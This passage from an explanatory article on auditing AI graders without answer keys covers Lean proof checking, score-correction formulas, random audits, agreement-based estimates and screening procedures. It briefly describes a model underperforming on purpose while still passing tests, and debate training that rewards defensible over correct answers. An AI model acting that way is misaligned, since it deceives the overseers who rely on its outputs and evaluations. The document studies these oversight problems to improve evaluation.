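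The team had also adjusted the graders on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure false alarms, so the graders may do worse on new cases. Even if they don't, the 49% would not hold in real classrooms. If failures are ten times rarer there than in the test, the same graders would raise about ten false flags for every correct one.

Five other graders, which checked whether responses followed instructions in general, never became usable. The best version of each still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases. Each had to check a response against a long list of instructions that varied between conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues now prefer to pick the most important instructions and build a separate grader for each.

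### Mathematics without a key

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts from October 2026 had no answer key, but about 45% came with some code for the proof assistant Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew the next day had no such code. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

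A proof checker is very good at catching a wrong sign. In Lean, the part of the program that checks proofs, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. It can't be swayed by sophisticated methods or a familiar structure, unlike the graders of informal proofs described earlier.

Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code.

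Compiling the code is only the first step in properly checking a Lean proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four levels of checking.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The theorem's own proof has no gaps |
| List of axioms | The results it relies on have no gaps, and nobody has added an assumption |
| Replay of the stored proof | No code has slipped in a theorem that the kernel never checked |
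| Comparison with a trusted statement | The proof is of the intended formal statement, even if its code is malicious |

For the last level, someone writes the theorem statement separately. A tool builds the proof in isolation from the rest of the computer, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and can run it through a second, independently written checker. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that may be actively misleading. A bug could let a false theorem through, and Lean has had such a bug, but it would have to affect every checker used.

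### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement covered only *n* = 4, a case that Fermat proved, the checker would accept a valid proof of something much weaker than the theorem.

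A similar gap exists in OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author expects the release to pass the remaining checks. But in early October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

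Comparing the two requires a person who knows both Lean and the subject, and it can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false.

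In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) try to make this comparison possible for students who don't know Lean. Their system translates a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and translates each step back into ordinary language, so that students can see whether it checked the argument they meant. A language model writes both translations, so the translation back can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues also warn that the translation into Lean may silently repair a flawed argument. The formal proof is then valid, but the student's own proof still contains the mistake.

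OpenAI's other manuscripts have no answer key, so only expert readers can check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning in its notes that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

### What operators can learn from use

Running a grader on real work exposes problems that a fixed test can miss. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a supplier had upgraded the model that graded the responses. The responses had not become worse, and the team had to spend time finding the cause. OpenAI's reviewer found real defects in the company's products and inconsistencies in test data that the company had trusted. Reports like these are good evidence about whether people use a grader,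 how much of their time it wastes and whether they fix the problems it flags.

Reviewed flags are much weaker evidence about the errors a grader misses. MagicSchool's team reviewed the 88 flags from about 52,000 verdicts, but not the other verdicts. If an operator makes a grader flag outputs less readily, reviewers will usually accept a larger share of its flags, even if it now misses more errors. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to examine outputs that it passed.

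Even a careful reader of those outputs may not notice when one is worse than the model could have made it. For example, a model that could write a fast program may deliver a slower one that still passes its tests, and nothing in the program shows that the model could have done better.

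## How to audit a grader that has no answer key

An auditor can have an expert judge outputs that the grader has already judged, and treat the expert's verdicts, called trusted labels, as the truth. These labels are too expensive to buy for every output, but with a few hundred the auditor can estimate how often the grader is wrong and sometimes correct for its errors.

### Correcting a grader's score

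Suppose a grader accepts 72% of a system's answers, and an auditor wants to know what share is right. Let *θ* be that share, *q* the grader's acceptance rate, *s* its sensitivity and *α* its false acceptance rate. In these symbols, the formula that Collot and colleagues used for the share a grader accepts is

*q* = *s* · *θ* + *α* · (1 − *θ*) = *α* + (*s* − *α*) · *θ*.

Subtracting *α* and dividing by *s* − *α* gives

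*θ* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

If *s* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.3 on the trusted labels, the formula gives *θ* = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. The raw acceptance rate was only two points too high because the wrong answers that the grader accepted nearly balanced the right ones that it rejected. But if *α* is really 0.5 on the new outputs, *θ* is 0.22 / 0.4 = 0.55. The grader accepts 72% of answers in both cases, so auditors can't detect the higher *α* from the acceptance rate alone.

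The estimate becomes unstable as *s* approaches *α*, because the formula divides by the gap between them. An error of two percentage points in *q* moves *θ* by about three points when the gap is 0.6, and by 20 points when the gap is 0.1. If *s* equals *α*, the grader accepts the same share of answers regardless of how many are right, and no correction is possible.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. If *M* is the number of automatic verdicts, and experts have labelled *n*₁ right answers and *n*₀ wrong ones, the variance is

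[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *θ*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² · *α*(1 − *α*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *α*)².

More automatic grading shrinks only the first term. With *θ* = 0.7, unlimited automatic grading, and 100 labels of each kind, a grader with *s* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.3 gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If *α* is 0.8 instead, the standard error is 24 points. Both are larger than the 3.2 points that experts would get by labelling 200 randomly chosen answers without using the grader.

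Using a grader often doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. The grader would have saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under generous assumptions. On a similar test with images, it wouldn't have saved labels in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

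### Error rates measured on another system

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines this assumption for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and leave a record of each one. A grader's errors can depend on how long the record is, which tools the agent used and how the agent failed. Different agents leave different kinds of record, so error rates measured on one agent can be wrong for another, even if the agent's identity is hidden from the grader.

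If the true rates for the new system are *s*′ and *α*′, the corrected estimate is off by

[*θ* · (*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − *θ*) · (*α*′ − *α*)] / (*s* − *α*).

In the example, the true *θ* is 0.55 and *α*′ exceeds *α* by 0.2, so the error is 0.45 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.15, the difference between 0.70 and 0.55. When two systems have different errors of this kind, the correction can rank the worse one higher.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three graders that read the records of web-browsing agents. The graders accepted 84% to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results between 9.7 points too high and 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

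In the paper's own simulation of four agents, the correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always help. If a grader wrongly accepts some kind of failure 70% of the time, the majority verdict of three independent runs will accept that failure 78% of the time.

Another option is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each kind of output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes in one version of its method. This takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 kinds, 600 labels gave adequate coverage for only 21% of the new agent's records, while 4,800 gave it for 80%.

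### Random audits

Labeling a random sample of the new outputs is more reliable. Suppose the grader has accepted 72% of 10,000 answers, and experts label 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random.

| | Accepted by the grader | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99 | 11 |
| Wrong | 45 | 45 |

The grader accepted 45 wrong answers and rejected 11 right ones, so it accepted 34 too many out of 200, or 17%. Subtracting 17 points from 72% gives 55%. This estimate needs no error rates from elsewhere, and the sample provides current ones, with *s* = 99/110 = 0.9 and *α* = 45/90 = 0.5.

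A random audit still works if every available grader accepts the same 45 wrong answers. Comparing the graders would not reveal these errors, but a random sample includes such answers about as often as they occur. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that their version of a random audit is valid without assuming that the graders are unbiased or make independent errors. They also simulated three graders that all failed on the same items, about 8% of the total. The audit's 95% intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time, and bad graders only increased the number of human labels needed.

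The experts have to choose the outputs at random. If they had picked 200 answers for convenience and found 110 right, they could conclude from the labels alone only that between 1.1% and 99.1% of the 10,000 answers are right, because the other 9,800 could all be wrong or all be right.

An auditor may still check some outputs more often than others. Each output needs a known chance *π* of selection, and that chance must be above zero. If *m* is a prediction of the label from the graders' verdicts, *Y* is the expert's label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and *R* is 1 for audited outputs and 0 for the rest, the estimate is the average over all outputs of

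*m* + (*R*/*π*) · (*Y* − *m*).

An audited output with a 5% chance of selection therefore counts 20 times in the correction.

An expert's label adds most where it is hard to predict, and disagreement between graders is a poor guide to where that is. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, concentrating on outputs the graders disagreed about took clearly more labels than choosing outputs uniformly at random. Their own method uses the labels collected so far to estimate how hard an expert's label is to predict. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to estimate a grader's agreement with people to within an interval ten points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100.

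The confidence a model states in its answers can also help, even if it is badly inflated. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into groups by confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

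Auditors also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the confidence interval seems narrow enough, which makes ordinary intervals unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues checked 95% intervals after each of 3,000 outputs, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

A random audit estimates an average, so it can easily miss rare failures. If experts check 200 accepted outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 bad outputs per million accepted. Gao and colleagues also assume that the outputs keep coming from the same population and that the human labels contain no errors.

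### How few labels a grader can save

Combining a grader's verdicts with random labels can reduce the number of labels needed, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the grader's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited automatic grading, each label can be worth at most

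1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels used alone. In the audit of 200 answers, *ρ*² is about 0.20, so each label is worth 1.24. A job that would need 1,000 labels without the grader needs about 800 with it.

Their main theorem covers a grader that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case *ρ*² is at most one half, so the grader can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. Suppose the model answers wrongly 10% of the time and the grader misjudges 10% of the answers. The grader then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, which makes the number of wrong answers harder to estimate from its verdicts.

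Dorner and colleagues found that graders saved fewer labels in practice. On exam questions and chatbot comparisons, a label used with a grader was worth less than two labels used alone, except in a few cases where the grader was stronger than the model it graded.

The theorem does not apply if checking is much easier than doing the task. For a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four instead of two, and it keeps rising as the grader improves. The result is therefore a problem mainly when an older model grades a newer one on tasks where judging takes the same knowledge as answering.

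A grader that often agrees with experts may not be useful either. Suppose a weaker model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the key, and 80 of them are right. Two better models also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, the first model gets 5 right and the second gets 10. Each of these extra right answers contradicts the key, so the first model scores 95 and the second scores 90, even though the second is more accurate. In general, Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 95% agreement could still rank two models wrongly unless the models differ by more than ten points.

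### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without trusted labels, auditors can compare several graders. A latent class model treats the correct verdict on each answer as hidden and estimates the graders' error rates that best explain their verdicts. The best-known version, by Dawid and Skene, dates from 1979.

Suppose three graders each accept 72% of answers, and any two both accept 59.4%. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two would both accept 51.8% (0.72²). The model assumes that graders err independently among correct answers and among incorrect ones, so it attributes all of the extra agreement to whether the answers are correct.

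Let *c*<sub>jk</sub> be the covariance between the verdicts of graders *j* and *k*, here 0.594 − 0.518 = 0.076. Let *T* be the average product of all three graders' deviations from their acceptance rates, and let *J* be a grader's Youden's J, *s* − *α*. Independence implies that

*c*<sub>jk</sub> = *θ*(1 − *θ*) · *J*<sub>j</sub> · *J*<sub>k</sub>

*T* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) · (1 − 2*θ*) · *J*₁ · *J*₂ · *J*₃.

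These four equations, one for each pair of graders and one for all three, have four unknowns. If all three graders accept the same 51.8% of the answers, the solution is *θ* = 0.70 and *J* = 0.6 for each grader, which gives *s* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.3. The solution also requires each grader to be better than chance. Two graders are generally too few to determine the unknowns.

This method fails when graders make the same errors. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right. All three graders accept those 600, along with 200 wrong answers that rest on a misconception they share, and reject the other 200. Their verdicts always match, so the model estimates that the graders are perfect and that 800 answers are right. The verdicts would be the same if that were true, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the verdicts.

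Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes suggest that their errors are rarely independent. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-grader estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the graders' errors became more dependent. The error of a random audit of 10% of the outputs stayed within 1 point. Ameur and colleagues recommend allowing for a stated amount of dependence and reporting a range, but choosing that amount requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

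In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) build the dependence into the model. An Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, gives each grader *j* a tendency *h*<sub>j</sub> to accept and each pair a coupling *W*<sub>jk</sub>. If *V*<sub>j</sub> is 1 when grader *j* accepts and 0 when it rejects, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

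exp(Σ *h*<sub>j</sub> · *V*<sub>j</sub> + Σ *W*<sub>jk</sub> · *V*<sub>j</sub> · *V*<sub>k</sub>),

where the second sum runs over pairs. A positive coupling means that two graders accept together more often than their separate tendencies explain. The tendencies and couplings can differ between right and wrong answers. If the couplings are the same for both, the best rule is a weighted vote that can count redundant graders for less. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which graders agree.

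Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence between graders can reduce accuracy no matter how many graders there are. In one example, every grader accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so each is useless alone. But the graders mostly agree on right answers and don't on wrong ones. A rule that uses this pattern makes almost no errors with enough graders, while one that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common label. On three real datasets, their models did better than the older methods. Still, even a richer model cannot distinguish cases that produce the same verdicts, so it would also fail with the three graders who share a misconception.

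Sometimes an auditor only needs to know which of several systems is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that a grader's right-or-wrong verdicts can be enough to identify it without any labels. If the grader has the same error rates for every system and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, a better system always has a higher acceptance rate, though the systems' true scores remain unknown.

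With three or more grades, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the order of the systems. If one system gets more top marks and more bottom marks than another, which one is better depends on how good the answers with middle marks really are. The positive result also assumes that error rates are equal across systems, which was not true for the web-browsing agents.

### Planted errors

An auditor can expose a weak grader by planting errors in outputs, without anyone having to label natural outputs. If the grader approves an invoice after the auditor has changed the total, it has failed at checking totals. The auditor also needs clean outputs to count false alarms, as in tests of critics.

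Catching the planted errors is weaker evidence, because natural errors may be harder to detect. Suppose the grader that accepts 72% of answers misses only 5% of planted errors. An auditor who uses 5% as the grader's false acceptance rate gets *θ* = 0.67 / 0.85 = 0.79. If the grader misses half of the natural errors, the true *θ* is 0.55. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of.

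### Repeated runs

An even easier test is to grade the same output twice. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini changed 8% of its verdicts about which of two answers was better when asked again. Unless the two answers are equally good, one of the conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so a grader that changes 8% of its verdicts is wrong at least 4% of the time.

Scores on a scale vary more. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score responses to 5,000 requests ten times each, without a reference. The most consistent models gave a response its most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

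The scores also bunched near the top. On a ten-point scale, some graders' scores averaged between 7 and 8 even for the worse response in each pair. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better response higher in 50% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42%.

Girrbach and colleagues found that weighting a grader's possible scores by its internal probabilities gives finer scores. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 9, its weighted score is 8.4, which barely changes between runs. Weighted scores matched or beat ordinary ones on most comparisons of response pairs.

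Stability alone doesn't show that a grader is accurate, since a program that accepts every answer never changes its verdict. Removing a suspected bias without labels is also risky. Graders often favour long answers, so a developer might adjust the scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested this on a dataset with seven answers per question, in which longer answers tended to be better. After the adjustment, the share of the two best answers that the grader picked out fell from 58% to 52%. A developer therefore needs to know whether length reflects quality in the data before removing its effect.

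### One rule or a whole rulebook

Verdicts on related questions can contradict each other, as with the chess program whose evaluations changed when the board was rotated. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions between a grader's verdicts on single rules and its verdict on a whole rulebook, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

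In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when given all 57 rules, including that one.

A response that breaks one rule breaks the rulebook, so the verdict on the rulebook should match the most serious verdict on any single rule. Liao and colleagues tested six graders on 500 conversations. These two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the rulebook had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. For about two thirds to four fifths of the rules, depending on the grader, the rate of reported violations changed significantly under the full rulebook, almost always falling. The affected rules included some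 of the most important, such as preventing imminent harm.

When the graders had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched the list, so they were not simply bad at combining verdicts. But the listed verdicts were more lenient than those from separate checks. Requiring the list reduced the conflicts for three graders and increased them for two. Training a grader to be consistent and rewriting the rules both helped.

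A conflict proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Checking each rule separately can be too strict. If a grader wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time on each rule, and these errors are independent, checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false report for 44% of flawless responses. This may explain some of the growth in conflicts. The right verdict can also be debatable. On their project website, Liao and colleagues show a chatbot telling a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. gpt-oss-120b found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but rated the advice safe when it checked all the rules together.

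Consistent verdicts can still all be wrong. For example, a grader that misreads the rule on medical advice the same way every time would pass a consistency test.

### Screening before experts get involved

Since these tests are cheap, they are useful for eliminating bad graders before experts spend time on the rest. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, set out such a procedure and tried it on a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. They wrote down a rule for each stage:

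1. Choose qualities that a rubric can define, and leave exact facts to ordinary programs.
2. Look for missing, duplicated or constant scores.
3. Compare each local grader (one that runs on the institution's own computers) with two commercial models. Keep it if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other on most of the qualities.
4. Check whether a grader favours models from its own family.
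5. Check whether the choice of chatbot depends on which grader scores it.
6. Have experts grade the responses without seeing the graders' scores, and compare the graders' agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

The screening found that some of one chatbot's responses had been cut off, which affected its scores. It also found that one commercial grader reported false claims that no other grader confirmed. Two of the three local graders passed the comparison with the commercial models. One chatbot scored higher than the other in 29 of 35 combinations of grader and quality, but the differences were too uncertain to decide between them.

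DeShong and colleagues did not carry out the sixth stage, and they state that the other stages cannot show whether a grader is accurate. The third stage can even remove a good grader, because if the two commercial models share a mistake, a local grader that avoids it will agree with them less.

### Outputs that nobody can check

The main objection to auditing is that it relies on cases somebody can check. Experts must be able to label the outputs in a random audit, and testers must understand an error to plant it. But people most want a grader's help with outputs that no expert can label, and a grader that does well on checkable cases may not do well on those.

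Without further assumptions, auditing only the checkable outputs leaves a wide range of possible success rates for the full set. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulated examples, 20% of an agent's attempts were of a kind with no labels. Successful attempts among the others made up 44.5% of the total, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short records to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the possible range. If nobody can check any of the outputs, the range is 0% to 100%.

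It is sometimes reasonable to extend results from checkable cases to uncheckable ones. Many outputs that people call uncheckable just take a lot of work to check, and a few weeks of an expert's time or a repeated experiment could settle a small random sample of them. A hard task may also consist of many ordinary ones. Checking whether a cited passage supports a sentence is much the same job in a 200-page report as in a two-page one. If a grader's error rates stay level as checkable cases get harder, it is more plausible that they will stay level on slightly harder cases. Recchia and colleagues add that it matters whether a grader finds the real flaw, because one that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may be using a shortcut that fails on harder problems.

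What makes an output hard for people to check often makes it hard for the grader too. The graders of web-browsing agents did worst on the longest records, and the graders of finance answers were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Experiments can miss this problem. Recchia and colleagues point out that many tests of oversight create difficulty artificially, for instance by withholding a story from the judge, and that success on these tests may not carry over to problems that are hard in themselves.

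They also describe how debate could get worse on harder problems. Suppose a model has to argue for the most likely next word in a complicated document. It may predict the word well from thousands of small patterns that it cannot put into words. If another word is easier to defend, training to win debates rewards the model for choosing that one. The same could happen wherever a model is better at recognising patterns than at explaining them.

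Bowkis and colleagues expect training to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the rest. If so, the uncheckable outputs would contain a different mix of errors from the checkable ones, and a steady trend among the checkable ones would not reveal the difference. The trusted labels would also be wrong on tasks where experts make systematic mistakes.

Extending an audit is therefore much easier to justify when outputs are hard to check because of their length or cost than when they involve ideas that nobody understands well. In either case, an auditor can at least calculate how much worse the grader would have to be to change a decision. The table does this for the grader that accepts 72% of answers, with its sensitivity fixed at 0.9.

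| False acceptance rate on the hard outputs | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 10% |

If a developer needs at least half of the answers to be right, the decision holds as long as the false acceptance rate stays below 0.54. A measured rate of 0.1 on checkable cases leaves a large margin for harder cases, while 0.5 leaves almost none. The calculation should also allow for a change in sensitivity, because sensitivity fell sharply on the long web-browsing records.

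### A practical order

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no experts, since a grader that fails them may not be worth an expert's time.

| Step | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for missing, constant or cut-off results | Faults in the software around the grader | Every verdict |
| 2. Grade the same outputs several times | Verdicts that are largely random | Errors that the grader repeats |
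| 3. Compare verdicts that should agree, such as one rule and the full rulebook | Large contradictions on the cases tested | Consistent misreadings |
| 4. Plant errors, and include the clean versions | Blindness to obvious errors of those kinds, and rejecting everything | Natural errors, and kinds nobody planted |
| 5. If the grader relies on a critic, test whether the critic is better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones | A critic that adds nothing | Errors that both miss |
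| 6. Have experts label a random sample of real outputs, including ones that the grader accepted | A high average error rate on outputs that experts can judge | Rare failures, and errors that experts miss |
| 7. Buy extra labels for the hardest outputs that experts can still judge | A sharp rise in errors up to that level of difficulty | Anything harder |
| 8. Calculate how high the error rate on the remaining outputs could go before the decision changes | Relying on a conclusion that a small rise in errors would overturn | The true error rate on those outputs |

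Only steps 6 and 7 measure how often the grader is wrong on real outputs, so a limited budget should go mostly to them. A developer who cannot afford either step does not have a good enough estimate of the grader's accuracy for a decision with serious consequences, whatever the results of the other steps.

An audit also goes out of date. MagicSchool's grader for factual accuracy changed overnight when a supplier upgraded the model behind it, and training a system against a grader changes the outputs that the grader receives. Continuously labelling a small random sample would catch both kinds of change, which a large audit before launch would miss.
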